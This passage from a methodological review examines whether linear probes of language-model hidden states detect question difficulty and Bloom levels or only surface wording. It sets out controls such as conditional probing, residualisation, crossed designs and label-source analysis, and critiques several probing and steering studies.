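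A probe in a middle layer may still be reading wording, because wording can affect a hidden state even when a linear probe can't easily recover the words from it. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well linear probes could recover each input token from its hidden state. Recovery was worse at middle depths, but those were also the layers where wording most often misled the models in the paper's other tests.

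An untrained-model baseline uses the same architecture with random weights. Its hidden states still depend on the input tokens, so a probe can often learn from them. The comparison shows how much of the score comes from training the model, but studies differ in which weights they leave untrained. Hewitt and Liang put untrained upper layers on top of ELMo's trained word vectors, which tests whether context matters. A linear probe on this model reached 96.3% on part-of-speech tags, close to the 97.2% for the trained model. Li and colleagues tested whether training matters at all by resetting every weight in GPT-2, and their linear probe fell from 89.6% to 38.8%.

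If a difficulty probe does clearly better on a trained model than on an untrained one, that shows only that training helped. The improvement could come from what the model learned about synonyms and topics, rather than from anything it might have learned about difficulty.

### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's score can hide information in the hidden states. Suppose word counts identify the right Bloom level for 80 of 100 questions, and hidden states reveal it only for the other 20. Ignoring lucky guesses, the probe scores 20% and the baseline 80%. The difference is −60 points, even though the hidden states reveal the level for every question that the word counts miss.

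Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline features to both probes. If B stands for the baseline features and h for the hidden state, the procedure is:

1. Train one probe on B and h together.
2. Train another on B, with zeros in place of h.
3. Subtract the second score from the first.

conditional gain = score(B, h) − score(B, 0)

In the example, the two sources together identify all 100 levels, so the gain is 100 − 80 = 20 points. This gain measures what the hidden states add and isn't reduced by information they lack.

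In RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, conditional probing showed that only the part-of-speech information already available from the embedding layer fades in the later layers, while the information that depends on context persists much deeper. Subtracting the embedding layer's score had suggested that part-of-speech information as a whole fades. Conditioning did not change the trend for sentiment or for the names of people and places.

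The result still depends on the choice of B. If B contains only length, the gain includes everything that vocabulary contributes. The gain can also include a feature that B does contain, if the hidden states encode it in a different form. In the short English passages of Kogan and colleagues, difficulty followed the logarithm of sentence length more closely than length itself. If B contains raw length and the hidden states contain something closer to the logarithm, a linear probe will show a gain that comes only from length.

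With only a few hundred training questions, adding thousands of numbers from a hidden state to the surface features can make the combined probe overfit. The gain over surface features alone then looks too small or even negative.

*Beyond Decodability* (2026) predicts the hidden states from the features, the reverse of what a probe does. A researcher could predict the hidden states from length, word counts and difficulty together, then leave out difficulty and see whether the predictions get worse. If they don't, difficulty adds nothing beyond length and word counts. This method handles correlated features well, but it can easily miss a property that accounts for a tiny part of the variation in the hidden states, even if a probe could read that property accurately.

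### Partial correlation and residualisation

Partial correlation measures how closely a probe's output follows the label once both have been adjusted for a surface feature. Let p be the probe's output, y the labelled difficulty and c the length of the question. The steps are:

1. Predict p from c with a linear regression and keep the errors, or residuals.
2. Do the same for y.
3. Correlate the two sets of residuals.

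With a single feature, this gives:

r(p, y | c) = (r_py − r_pc · r_yc) / √((1 − r_pc²)(1 − r_yc²))

Suppose a probe's output has a correlation of 0.60 with difficulty and 0.80 with length. If length has a correlation of 0.70 with difficulty, the partial correlation between the output and difficulty, controlling for length, is (0.60 − 0.56) / √(0.36 × 0.51), or about 0.09. If length has a correlation of only 0.50 with difficulty, the partial correlation is (0.60 − 0.40) / √(0.36 × 0.75), or about 0.38. A probe with a raw correlation of 0.60 can therefore look worthless or fairly good, depending on how strongly length predicts difficulty.

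The formula also works for Spearman correlations if one replaces the values with ranks. It removes only the linear effect of features the researcher has measured. If medium-length questions are the easiest and very short and very long ones are hard, a linear adjustment may remove almost none of length's effect.

Residualisation applies the same idea before training the probe. The researcher predicts each number in the hidden state from the surface features and subtracts the prediction:

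h_res = h − (a + Bc)

Here c is the list of surface features for a question, and a regression estimates the constants a and the weights B. If one number in the hidden state rises by 0.02 for each additional word, the length adjustment for a 30-word question subtracts 0.6 from it. The probe is then trained on the adjusted hidden states. The study of planning mentioned earlier uses this technique, called residualisation, and neuroscientists use it when predicting what someone is seeing or thinking from brain recordings. For instance, *Family lexicon* removes the effect of name length from recordings made while participants think about familiar people and places.

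The regression that removes surface features must be fitted only to the training questions in each cross-validation fold. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tried to predict people's sex from brain scans without relying on brain size, because men's brains are larger on average. When they fitted the regression once to the whole dataset, the classifier did worse than it should have, and in some cases significantly worse than chance. Fitting the regression separately in each fold removed this bias.

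Residualisation can also make a confound worse. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) tested an extreme case in which the confound was the label itself, so removing it from the features should have left little to predict the label from. Instead, on data about bank customers, residualisation raised the AUROC of a small decision tree from 0.75 to 0.98. When they shuffled every feature to remove any real information, the AUROC was 0.48 without residualisation and 0.99 with it. The subtraction had shifted the values for the two groups by slightly different amounts, and the tree could detect the difference. Logistic regression, which is linear, got worse after residualisation, as it should. These results are a good reason to use a linear probe with residualisation and to repeat the analysis on shuffled features.

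A low score after residualisation is ambiguous, because removing from the hidden states everything that length predicts can also remove much of a real difficulty estimate. With a correlation of 0.70 between length and difficulty, length accounts for 49% of the variation in difficulty. Whether the adjustment is appropriate depends on why length and difficulty are correlated. If long questions are hard because they contain more steps, the adjustment discards part of what the researcher wants to measure.

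### Matching, held-out groups and crossed designs

The remaining controls change which questions the researcher uses. In length matching, the researcher sorts the questions into narrow length bands, such as 20 to 29 words, and keeps equal numbers of easy and hard questions in each band. Matching only the average length isn't enough, because the hard questions might include both the shortest and the longest.

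The same procedure works for other features. In the pool of workbook and contest questions described earlier, keeping 50 easy and 50 hard questions from each source lowers the dollar-sign classifier's accuracy from 90% to 50%, but it also discards 800 of the 1,000 questions. The remaining hard workbook questions may be unusual in other ways, such as being marked as "challenge" problems.

Matching by discarding examples to balance a confound can make a classifier look better than it is. In simulations by Snoek and colleagues, it tended to remove the hardest examples to classify, which inflated the score on the rest. They consider it better to prevent confounds when designing a study, where possible.

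Researchers can hold out whole groups without discarding data by keeping every question from a given source, topic or template on the same side of the train/test split. If the groups are opening verbs, the probe might train on Create questions that begin with "design" or "compose" and be tested on ones that begin with "invent". The probe then can't score well by memorising verbs, but it can still do so by recognising synonyms. Holding out topics prevents a probe from scoring well by learning the typical difficulty of each subject. Neither split removes a confound that all groups share, so if long questions are harder in every subject, a probe that measures length will still score well.

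A crossed design varies the label and the surface feature independently, so that every combination occurs equally often. For difficulty and answer format, it needs easy and hard questions in both open and multiple-choice form. Suppose a probe gives these average predictions on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Open answer | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Hard | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Hard questions score 0.2 higher than easy ones in either format, and multiple-choice questions score 0.3 higher than open ones at either difficulty. The probe responds to both difficulty and format, but more to format. If the dataset had contained only easy open questions and hard multiple-choice questions, the averages would have been 0.2 and 0.7, and the gap of 0.5 would have looked like an effect of difficulty alone. Researchers have used this kind of two-by-two design to study how models represent prompts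 that test them.

Crossed designs give the clearest evidence about the features they vary, but none about other features. They can also introduce new cues. If a language model rewrites open questions as multiple-choice ones, the rewritten versions may share that model's style. Researchers should also measure difficulty again after the change, because people can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question.

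### Why a probe can rely on wording even if the model represents difficulty

A probe can fail one of these tests even when the model represents the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that even if the hidden states contain features that predict a concept perfectly, a linear probe may also give weight to features that merely correlate with it.

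Their proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same solution on perfectly separable data if training continues long enough. Suppose the hidden state has one number for difficulty and another for length, both centred on zero. There are two types of hard question, with easy questions as their mirror images:

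| Question | Difficulty feature | Length feature |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline hard | 1 | 1 |
| Clearly hard | 3 | −1 |
| Borderline easy | −1 | −1 |
| Clearly easy | −3 | 1 |

A probe that uses only the difficulty feature classifies every question correctly with a margin of 1. A probe that weights difficulty and length equally also classifies every question correctly, but with a margin of √2, or about 1.41, so training selects the mixed probe. Length can increase the margin without predicting the label across the whole dataset. Here it suggests the wrong label for the clearly hard and clearly easy questions, but it increases the margin because it helps with the borderline ones.

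The mixed probe fails when a question's length doesn't match its difficulty. A short, hard question with a difficulty feature of 1 and a length feature of −2 totals −1, so the probe classifies it as easy. A researcher might take this as evidence that the model represents only length, even though the hidden state contains a difficulty feature that classifies the question correctly.

One method for removing a concept trains a probe for it, deletes the direction that the probe uses and repeats the process. If the probe mixes length with difficulty, trying to delete length will also damage the difficulty feature. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, this method removed more useful information as the correlation between the concept and the main task increased, until the main classifier could only guess.

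It's better to break the correlation between difficulty and length in the training data than only in the test. Suppose the researcher adds borderline hard questions that are short, with a difficulty feature of 1 and a length feature of −1, and borderline easy questions that are long, with the signs reversed. A probe that weights the two features equally now has a margin of zero, because they cancel out on the new questions. The largest possible margin is 1, and only the probe that ignores length achieves it.

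## Probes for Bloom levels and what their rise across layers shows

Raimondi and Gabbrielli trained linear probes to sort questions into the six Bloom levels. The probes were right about 90% of the time, compared with 73% for a classifier that used word counts and 16.7% for guessing. Raimondi and Gabbrielli conclude that language models represent cognitive demand and form this representation in the early layers. Their labels make this hard to establish, because an algorithm assigned many of them, including all those for the top two levels, based on particular verbs in the question.

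### The experiment and its controls

The dataset has 1,128 English questions, 188 for each level, each 3 to 39 words long. Raimondi and Gabbrielli ran them through four models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Gemma 3 4B, and a version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek trained further. They saved the final token's hidden state at every layer and trained a separate logistic regression for each layer. They used six-fold cross-validation, training each probe on 940 questions and testing it on the other 188 in each fold.

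They also checked three kinds of surface information. A test for differences in length between the levels gave p = 0.053, just short of the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The levels may still differ in length, but with six groups of 188 questions each, this p-value means that level accounts for only about 1% of the variation in length. That is too little for length alone to explain an accuracy of 90%.

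A classifier trained on TF-IDF word counts scored 73%, and one trained on sentence embeddings scored 61%. Raimondi and Gabbrielli take the gap between these scores and the probes' 90% as evidence that wording alone does not explain the probes' accuracy.

Sentence embeddings, normally the stronger baseline, predicted the labels even less well than word counts did, which supports the paper's conclusion. However, embeddings mainly capture what a sentence is about, so "Define a binary tree" and "Design a binary tree" may have similar embeddings although they belong at opposite ends of Bloom's scale. The better performance of word counts also suggests that the labels depend partly on exact wording.

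### How an algorithm labelled the student questions

One of the two sources is a collection of questions that students asked in computer science courses. Zaman, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset of computer science course queries from students*, describe how they gathered 8,811 questions from 126 students at Independent University, Bangladesh. They compiled a list of verbs for each Bloom level, and an algorithm searched every question for those verbs. It awarded points for each level it found:

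| Level | Points |
|---|---|
| Remember | 10 |
| Understand | 20 |
| Apply | 20 |
| Analyze | 25 |
| Evaluate | 35 |
| Create | 40 |

A question with verbs from all six lists gets the maximum of 150 points.

The verbs in these questions determine the label, so anyone with the verb lists could reproduce the scores without understanding the questions. If "create" is on the Create list, "What does the create command do?" earns 40 points, although answering it only requires recalling a fact. Zaman and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They assigned each verb to a level by its most common use, not by its context in the question.

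The verb lists could explain much of the probes' lead over TF-IDF. They contain every form of each verb, such as "allow", "allows", "allowed" and "allowing". Unless a researcher first reduces words to their stems, TF-IDF has to learn each form separately, while a probe that has learned one form can probably recognise the others. The probe could then follow the lists better than TF-IDF does without reading cognitive demand.

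The labels also limit how well a probe of real cognitive demand could score. If experts agreed with the algorithm on 75% of the student questions, a probe that judged cognitive demand exactly as the experts do would match only 75% of the labels, while a probe that detected the listed verbs could match nearly all. High accuracy on such labels is good evidence about cognitive demand only if the labels are accurate.

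The points are also hard to turn into levels because some scores have more than one possible meaning. A score of 20 could mean Understand or Apply. A score of 35 could mean Evaluate, or Remember and Analyze together. A score of 40 could mean Create, or Understand and Apply together. The first release of the data had a different ambiguity because Zaman (2024), in *Dataset of Computer Science Course Queries from Students*, gave 20 points each to Analyze and Evaluate. Raimondi and Gabbrielli say that the scores in their dataset map onto Bloom levels, but they don't give the rule they used.

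### Which levels came from which source

The other source, *EduQG* (Hadifar, Bitew and colleagues, 2022), uses multiple-choice questions from OpenStax, a publisher of free textbooks. OpenStax supplied Bloom levels for 903 of them. Nearly three quarters of these were Remember questions, and none were at the top two levels, Evaluate and Create. Hadifar and colleagues suggest that those two levels are missing because they had removed mathematical, hypothetical and opinion questions.

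EduQG's counts show how many questions at each level Raimondi and Gabbrielli must have taken from the students:

| Level | Labelled questions in EduQG | Questions in the probing dataset | Minimum number from students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 660 | 188 | 0 |
| Understand | 114 | 188 | 74 |
| Apply | 110 | 188 | 78 |
| Analyze | 19 | 188 | 169 |
| Evaluate | 0 | 188 | 188 |
| Create | 0 | 188 | 188 |
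| Total | 903 | 1,128 | 697 |

If each EduQG question appears only once, then at least 697 of the 1,128 questions (62%) therefore come from the collection that the algorithm labelled. But EduQG has two versions of every question, an ordinary one and a fill-in-the-blank one. If the probing dataset includes both, the minimum falls to 526 (47%). Cross-validation could then put one version in the training data and the other in the test data, which would make the test easier.

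A probe could probably tell the two sources apart by subject. EduQG covers subjects such as biology, accounting and US history, while the students were studying data structures or taking an introduction to computers and research. A question containing the word "encomiendas", a Spanish colonial system of forced labour, almost certainly comes from a textbook. Length is a much weaker clue, since EduQG's questions average 12.3 words and the combined dataset averages 12.95.

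A classifier given only a question's source could reach at most 33% accuracy, because it could make only two different predictions, one for each source, and so get at most two of the six levels right. It would reach 33% if all the Remember questions came from EduQG and it predicted Remember for textbook questions and Create for student questions. The source could still help a probe that also uses verbs, because any question recognisable as a textbook question can't be Evaluate or Create.

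### What the errors show

Most of the probes' errors were between neighbouring levels, such as Analyze and Evaluate. Raimondi and Gabbrielli report that the average error was about one level for most classes, compared with 2.3 if the probes had picked wrong levels at random. The probes never confused distant levels such as Remember and Create. The two text-only classifiers made more scattered errors. Raimondi and Gabbrielli infer that the hidden states preserve the order of Bloom's taxonomy, and they note that people also find neighbouring levels hard to separate.

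The order is informative, because the probes were trained on the levels as six unrelated categories. But vocabulary could produce the same pattern. Verbs from neighbouring lists tend to have related meanings. For example, "describe" is closer to "define" than "design" is. Many verbs also appear at different levels in different teachers' lists. A probe that classified questions by the meaning of their main verb would therefore make mostly small errors. The source could also help separate the lower levels, which have textbook questions, from the higher ones, which have student questions. But TF-IDF has access to the source too, so the source alone doesn't explain why TF-IDF's errors were more scattered.

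Apply and Create are an exception to the pattern, because the probes repeatedly confused them even though they are three steps apart on Bloom's scale. Raimondi and Gabbrielli suggest this happens because questions at both levels are often phrased as instructions. If they are right, the probes respond to sentence form, at least for these two levels.

The point system is another possible explanation. If Raimondi and Gabbrielli treated every score of 40 as Create, some of their Create questions may contain an Understand verb and an Apply verb rather than a Create verb. "Explain how to use a stack" would be an example if "explain" and "use" are on those lists. Classifying that question as Apply would be reasonable, and the error would be in the label.

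### Controls that could separate verbs from cognitive demand

The simplest missing control is a baseline built from the labelling algorithm. Zaman and colleagues published their verb lists and code, so Raimondi and Gabbrielli could have counted the matches from each list and trained a classifier on those six counts. If it did as well as the probes on the student questions, the probes' accuracy would be no evidence of anything beyond surface wording.

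Researchers could also replace every listed verb with a blank and retrain the probes. If the probes still scored about 90%, they would have to be using something other than those verbs. A large drop would be harder to interpret, because masking the verb also removes much of the task. For example, the blank in "____ a binary search tree" could stand for "define", "draw" or "code". Questions whose verb doesn't match the task, such as the one about the create command, would give a clearer answer if experts relabelled them.

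Holding out a source would test whether the probes depend on its vocabulary or its labelling method. A probe trained on student questions could be scored on EduQG, but only for the lower four levels, and the Analyze score would be based on 19 questions. The reverse test would be even more limited, because EduQG has no Evaluate or Create questions to train on. Training on one of the two computer science courses and testing on the other would cover all six levels and change the topic, but the labels for both courses would still come from the algorithm.

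Holding out students would also be worthwhile. The 126 students contributed an average of 70 questions each, and some of them probably reused phrases. Zaman and colleagues removed questions that were at least 80% similar in spelling, which leaves pairs such as "What is a stack?" and "What is a queue?" in the data. With random cross-validation, a probe can learn a student's habits from some questions and use them to classify that student's other questions. Because the data are anonymous, this control would require collecting new data.

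Probing an untrained copy of each model would reveal how far token patterns alone can take a probe.

### An onset defined by a 90% threshold

Raimondi and Gabbrielli use the term "Cognitive Separability Onset" for the point at which the levels become easy to tell apart. They define it as the first layer where accuracy reaches 90%:

l* = min{l : A_l ≥ 0.90}

Here A_l is the probe's accuracy at layer l. The onset came at layer 2 of 36 in Qwen, layer 4 of 32 in both Llama and DeepSeek's version of Llama, and layer 11 of 34 in Gemma. Accuracy then stayed roughly level through the remaining layers.

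Any curve that rises past 90% has an onset by this definition, even if it climbs steadily without a jump at that layer. A threshold of 85% or 95% could put the onset at different layers and perhaps change the order of the models. With 1,128 questions, an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a layer at 89% may be no worse than the next one at 91%. If a curve is nearly flat around the threshold, the onset could easily move by several layers in another sample.

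The paper uses layer 5 to compare the models and in places calls it the onset layer, but layer 5 doesn't meet the paper's own definition of onset in any of the four models. Gemma doesn't reach 90% until layer 11. The four results also aren't fully independent, because DeepSeek's model started as a Llama model.

The early rise shows that a linear probe can predict these labels after little processing by the model. By layer 2, two rounds of attention could have moved information about the main verb to the final token, which in principle is enough to predict the label. Raimondi and Gabbrielli attribute the above-chance accuracy in the earliest layers to lexical cues, but they take the further rise as a sign that the model is refining its representation of cognitive level. Accuracy could also keep rising because the final token's representation includes information about more of the question's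 words.

An early onset is consistent with either a representation of cognitive demand or a verb detector. A model might encode in its early layers that a question calls for a design and not a definition, just as a person can often tell quickly, but it could also detect verbs that early. A useful comparison would be a probe trained at the same layers to identify which verb list a question draws on, with each list given an arbitrary label. If the two probes' curves rose together, the early onset wouldn't be evidence specific to cognitive demand.

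The score can plateau after the onset simply because each layer adds its output to the existing hidden state, where information can persist until a later layer cancels or obscures it. A steady score therefore doesn't show that the model has reached a judgement and is keeping it for later use.

### Why class averages can move apart

Raimondi and Gabbrielli support the onset with a measurement that involves no probe. For each layer, they average the hidden states of all questions at each Bloom level and measure the straight-line distance between the averages for neighbouring levels:

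D_l = ‖μ_(l,k+1) − μ_(l,k)‖

In this formula, μ_(l,k) is the average hidden state at layer l for level k. In Llama, the distances are small in the earliest layers, rise sharply from about layer 5 and keep growing. The other models follow a similar pattern. Raimondi and Gabbrielli argue that this confirms a real restructuring inside the model, because the distances are computed without training a classifier.

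The measurement avoids problems with the probe but not with the labels, because it uses the same questions. If Create questions tend to contain "design" and Evaluate questions tend to contain "judge", the averages for those levels also differ by verb. The averages can then move apart only because the model builds richer representations of the two verbs.

The distance between two levels' averages is also a poor measure of separation unless it is compared with the spread within each level. Suppose two averages are 1 unit apart at an early layer, where questions typically lie 2 units from their own level's average. If every number in the hidden states is ten times larger at a later layer, the averages will be 10 units apart and the spread will be 20, so the levels will overlap exactly as much as before.

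Hidden states tend to grow with depth because each layer adds to them, and the growth can be very uneven. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, a study of 25 language models, Li and Subramani (2025) found individual values of around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in a Llama model. Raimondi and Gabbrielli used different versions of these models, but a few values that large can dominate the distance between two averages.

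Even random groups would appear to move apart. If we divide questions into random groups of n, the expected squared distance between two group averages is

E‖μ_1 − μ_2‖² = 2σ² / n

where σ² is the average squared distance of a question's hidden state from the overall average. With n = 188, the distance is about 10% of σ at every layer. If σ grows fivefold across the network, so does the distance between the random groups. Shuffling the Bloom labels would therefore give Raimondi and Gabbrielli a baseline for how much of the growth comes from scale.

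Their results suggest that distance and separability don't always rise together. The Llama probe reaches 90% accuracy at layer 4, just before the distances start to rise sharply. In the later layers, the distances keep growing while accuracy hardly changes. The 100% ceiling on accuracy explains part of this, but growth in scale would produce the same pattern.

### Word information across layers

Whether the rise is lexical depends partly on how far through a model's layers information about words persists. Li and Subramani trained probes to identify a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. In English, linear probes identified the base form with 80% to 100% accuracy in the early layers, but accuracy fell with depth. Accuracy on inflection stayed at about 90% to 100% in almost all layers. The patterns were broadly similar in five other languages,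 with the steepest drop in base-form accuracy in Turkish, from 95% to 25%.

With Hewitt and Liang's control, selectivity for base forms was close to zero, so the probes learned arbitrary word labels about as well as real ones. A list that assigns verbs to Bloom levels also labels words, so a linear probe on the early layers should learn it easily. However, Li and Subramani read each word's hidden state at its own position, whereas a Bloom probe reads the final token, so attention must first move the information about the verb there.

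Raimondi and Gabbrielli's Bloom probes stay accurate in later layers, where base forms are harder to identify. This may not favour their account, because the probes could still be relying on the verb. Choosing among six levels is much easier than naming one base form out of thousands, so a hidden state could lose the difference between "design" and "devise" and still contain enough information to link the verb to Create. Li and Subramani similarly note that having far more base forms than inflections may explain part of the difference between their two curves.

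In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, token recovery dips at middle depths, partially rebounds, then declines again near the end, so lexical information does not simply give way to meaning. The study also compares the hidden states of an original sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares most of the original's words but means something else. For example, the three could be "The cup is on the table", "A cup sits on top of the table" and "The table is on the cup". A layer passes if the original and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor.

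Llama and Gemma models often failed to separate paraphrases from distractors. On one of the two datasets, the final token's hidden state consistently did worse than an average over all tokens, and the models became more reliable only in the later layers. All four Bloom onsets occur in the first third of the network, with probes that read the final token. At that depth, shared words still strongly influence which sentences have similar hidden states. This doesn't prove that the Bloom probes rely on shared words, since a probe can pick out a direction that has little effect on the overall distance between hidden states.

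Probes of grammar offer some evidence that wording affects how easily a probe can recover an abstract property. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) studied probes that reconstruct which words in a sentence depend on which others. In "She baked cookies", "cookies" depends on "baked", its head. The researchers scored 42 grammatical relations separately and asked why some were easier to recover than others.

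One factor was the diversity of the words that serve as heads. They measured it with a version of entropy that counts similar words as partly the same:

H = −Σ_x p(x) log₂ Σ_y Z_xy p(y)

Here p(x) is the share of heads that are the word x, and Z_xy is the similarity of words x and y, from 0 to 1. If a relation has two equally common heads with nothing in common, H is 1 bit. H falls to about 0.42 bits if their similarity is 0.5, and to zero if they are interchangeable.

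In a regression for BERT, the predicted score fell by about 8 percentage points with each additional bit of head diversity, and by about 17 points when the typical distance between the two words doubled. Head diversity, typical distance and the spread of distances together explained 74% of the variation between relations. Vigneaux and colleagues found the same effect of diversity in four other models and interpret it as a limit on how abstractly language models represent grammar.

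The finding is correlational, and relations with varied heads may be difficult for other reasons. But it suggests a test for Bloom probes. If they read cognitive demand itself, they should do nearly as well on Create questions with many different verbs as on those that repeat "design" and "create". A dataset labelled from a fixed list of verbs is poorly suited to this test because it includes few questions that express the same demand in other ways.

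### A steering test scored by the same probe

To find out whether a model uses what the probes read, Raimondi and Gabbrielli also tried steering, though only in Qwen3-4B-Instruct. For questions at level k, they computed the difference between the average Create hidden state at a layer and the average for level k, then added a multiple of it while the model ran:

v = μ_Create − μ_k

x_steered = x + αv

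α controls the strength of the intervention. The effect was measured by using the probe to predict the Bloom level of the steered hidden state. On average, steering raised the predicted level by about 1 to 1.5 steps, and stronger interventions had larger effects.

Much of that effect follows from how the steering vector is defined. Steering moves the average hidden state for level k from μ_k to μ_k + α(μ_Create − μ_k). With α = 1, this equals μ_Create, the centre of the examples labelled Create in the probe's training data. A probe at the same layer should therefore predict higher levels whether or not the model uses the direction. A probe at a later layer also tests whether the added vector survives the processing in between, but it often will.

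The same procedure would work for a surface feature such as length. If a researcher took the difference between the average hidden states of long and short questions and added it to a question's hidden state, a length probe would predict a longer question. That wouldn't show that the model uses question length to decide what to write. Similarly, if the Bloom probe relies on verbs, steering towards Create might only make the hidden state resemble one produced by the verb "design".

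Raimondi and Gabbrielli recognise this problem and call the change in the probe's prediction necessary but not sufficient evidence, so they looked at the text that Qwen generated. In one example, the unsteered model asked about the key differences between a histogram and a bar graph. After steering at layer 5, it asked about the key features of the graph and how to interpret its data. They see this as a shift towards analysis and interpretation. But Krathwohl's outline of the revised taxonomy puts both comparing and interpreting under Understand, so it isn't clear that the Bloom level rose.

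In other examples, the probe's score rose as the text got worse. Under steering at layer 20, Qwen began repeating words such as "graph" and "interpretation", yet the probe still registered a higher cognitive level. With α = 5, the predicted level continued to rise while the text again became repetitive. A higher score therefore can't establish that the model is thinking at a higher level.

They did not use an independent measure because, they argue, no automatic classifier can reliably assign Bloom levels to free-form text from a model, and existing tools are designed for educational questions that people write. This is a fair objection to automatic scoring, but teachers could have rated a sample of steered and unsteered outputs without knowing which was which. Rating outputs steered with random vectors of the same length would have shown whether any disturbance of that size changes the ratings.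 Li and Subramani also used a classifier to score their steering experiments on inflection, which have the same weakness, and they list the lack of a test on generated text among their limitations.

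## Probes for human-rated difficulty compared with text-only classifiers

Contest mathematics problems are a fairer test than Bloom levels because their difficulty labels depend on how many students solved each problem rather than on a list of verbs. Probes predict these labels with correlations of up to 0.88. A classifier that uses only word counts reaches 0.72 to 0.74, so much, but not all, of what the probes predict can also be predicted from vocabulary.

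### Sixty models on contest problems

Lugoloobi and Russell trained linear probes on 60 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They drew 500 questions from each of three parts of Ding and colleagues' collection: American mathematics contests (the "AMC" subset), programming problems from the website Codeforces, and grade-school word problems from GSM8K. The difficulty labels for AMC and Codeforces come from people's results, while those for GSM8K come from language models' answers.

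To measure the effect of model size, they fitted the formula

1 − ρ = C · N^(−α)

where ρ is the Spearman correlation of a model's best probe, N is the number of parameters and C is a constant. A larger α means that the gap to a perfect score shrinks faster as models grow. The last column of the table converts α into the share of the gap that a tenfold increase in size would close.

| Questions | Best model | Weakest model | α | Gap closed by 10× size |
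|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.045 | 10% |
| Codeforces | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.066 | 14% |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.020 | 5% |

On AMC, a tenfold increase in model size would typically raise the score from 0.85 to about 0.865. The trend is loose, since size explains 40% of the variation in the logarithm of the gap on AMC and 12% on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B scores 0.84 on AMC, and the best model, 140 times as large, scores 0.88. Perhaps small models can recognise hard problems they can't solve, as people often can. But a nearly flat trend would also be expected if the probes mostly read topic and vocabulary, which small models represent well.

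Codeforces scores depend more on the model. A linear probe scores 0.65 on the base version of Llama-3.1-70B and 0.81 after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The programming problems are the same, so the difference must come from how easily the probe can extract the information, but this doesn't show what the information is about.

The published scores are slightly too high because Lugoloobi and Russell chose the best layer and token position using the same cross-validation folds that produced the scores. The bias is probably small, since the sampling error is about 0.01 with 500 questions and a correlation of 0.88. More seriously, they report no text-only baseline, so readers cannot tell from their results how close a classifier could get to 0.88 using only the words.

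They interpret the gap between AMC and GSM8K as a sign that models encode human difficulty better than difficulty for other models. However, the two kinds of difficulty are closely related on GSM8K. Ding and colleagues asked 50 people to compare pairs of questions, and the majority agreed with the model-derived ranking on 94% of the GSM8K pairs where that ranking showed a clear difference. If the GSM8K labels mostly match human judgement, the fact that they came from models probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

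The range of questions may matter more. GSM8K contains only grade-school word problems, while the AMC subset ranges from middle-school contest problems to problems near olympiad level. Broad differences in subject and level are easier to predict than small differences between similar word problems, so the same probing method would probably score higher on AMC regardless of who supplied the labels.

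Lugoloobi and Russell also tracked the probes while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to solve mathematics problems with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The AMC probes stayed stable or improved, while some GSM8K probes in the early and middle layers lost up to half their score. A text-only classifier would score the same throughout, because the questions don't change. Training therefore changed how easily probes could read the labels from the hidden states. After adjustment for training progress, checkpoints with better AMC probes also solved more test problems. The checkpoints came from a single training run, and neighbouring ones are nearly the same model, so the evidence for a link is weaker than the reported p-value of less than 0.001 suggests.

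### DeepMath and the test on grade-school problems

Lee and colleagues, in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, trained a linear regression on the last prompt token's hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their questions came from DeepMath, a large mathematics dataset with difficulty levels from 3 to 9 in steps of 0.5. The probe's average predictions follow the labels closely:

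| Labelled level | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 2.7 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 7.6 | 9.6 |

Averages can rise this steadily even when predictions for individual questions are widely scattered. Lee and colleagues give neither a correlation nor a text-only baseline, so their results are hard to compare with those on AMC.

Lee and colleagues describe the labels as human annotations, but they come from GPT-4o. He, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepMath-103K*, had GPT-4o rate each problem six times using the guidelines of Art of Problem Solving, a website for contest mathematics, and averaged the ratings. They acknowledge that this could introduce bias. The labels do carry information about difficulty, since Lee and colleagues found that several models' accuracy fell as the level rose. Still, a probe that predicts the labels is predicting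 GPT-4o's ratings, which may depend partly on topic and notation.

DeepMath (He et al.) also pools sources that differ in difficulty. It combines 95,000 problems at level 5 or above, mostly from a mathematics forum, with 8,000 at levels 3 to 5 from another dataset, so a probe could identify many of the easier problems by their source. The probe's average prediction jumps by 1.1 between levels 4.5 and 5, where the main collection begins, compared with about 0.6 for a typical half-level step. But it jumps by the same amount between 8.5 and 9, where the source doesn't change, so the first jump is only weak evidence that the probe detects the source.

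Lee and colleagues then applied the probe to GSM8K, which was absent from its training data. It predicted low difficulty, as they expected for elementary-school arithmetic, and they conclude that the representation generalises. This does test transfer, but the test is easy because GSM8K is so different from most of DeepMath. A typical GSM8K question is a short story about someone buying, sharing or counting things, with small whole numbers and little notation, while one of DeepMath's level 8 problems asks for a line integral around an ellipse. A probe that had learned to associate formulas and university subjects with high difficulty would also give GSM8K low scores.

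Two questions that reverse the usual association would be more informative:

- A shop sells eggs only in boxes of 6, 9 and 20. What is the largest number of eggs that you can't buy exactly?
- What is the order of the trivial group?

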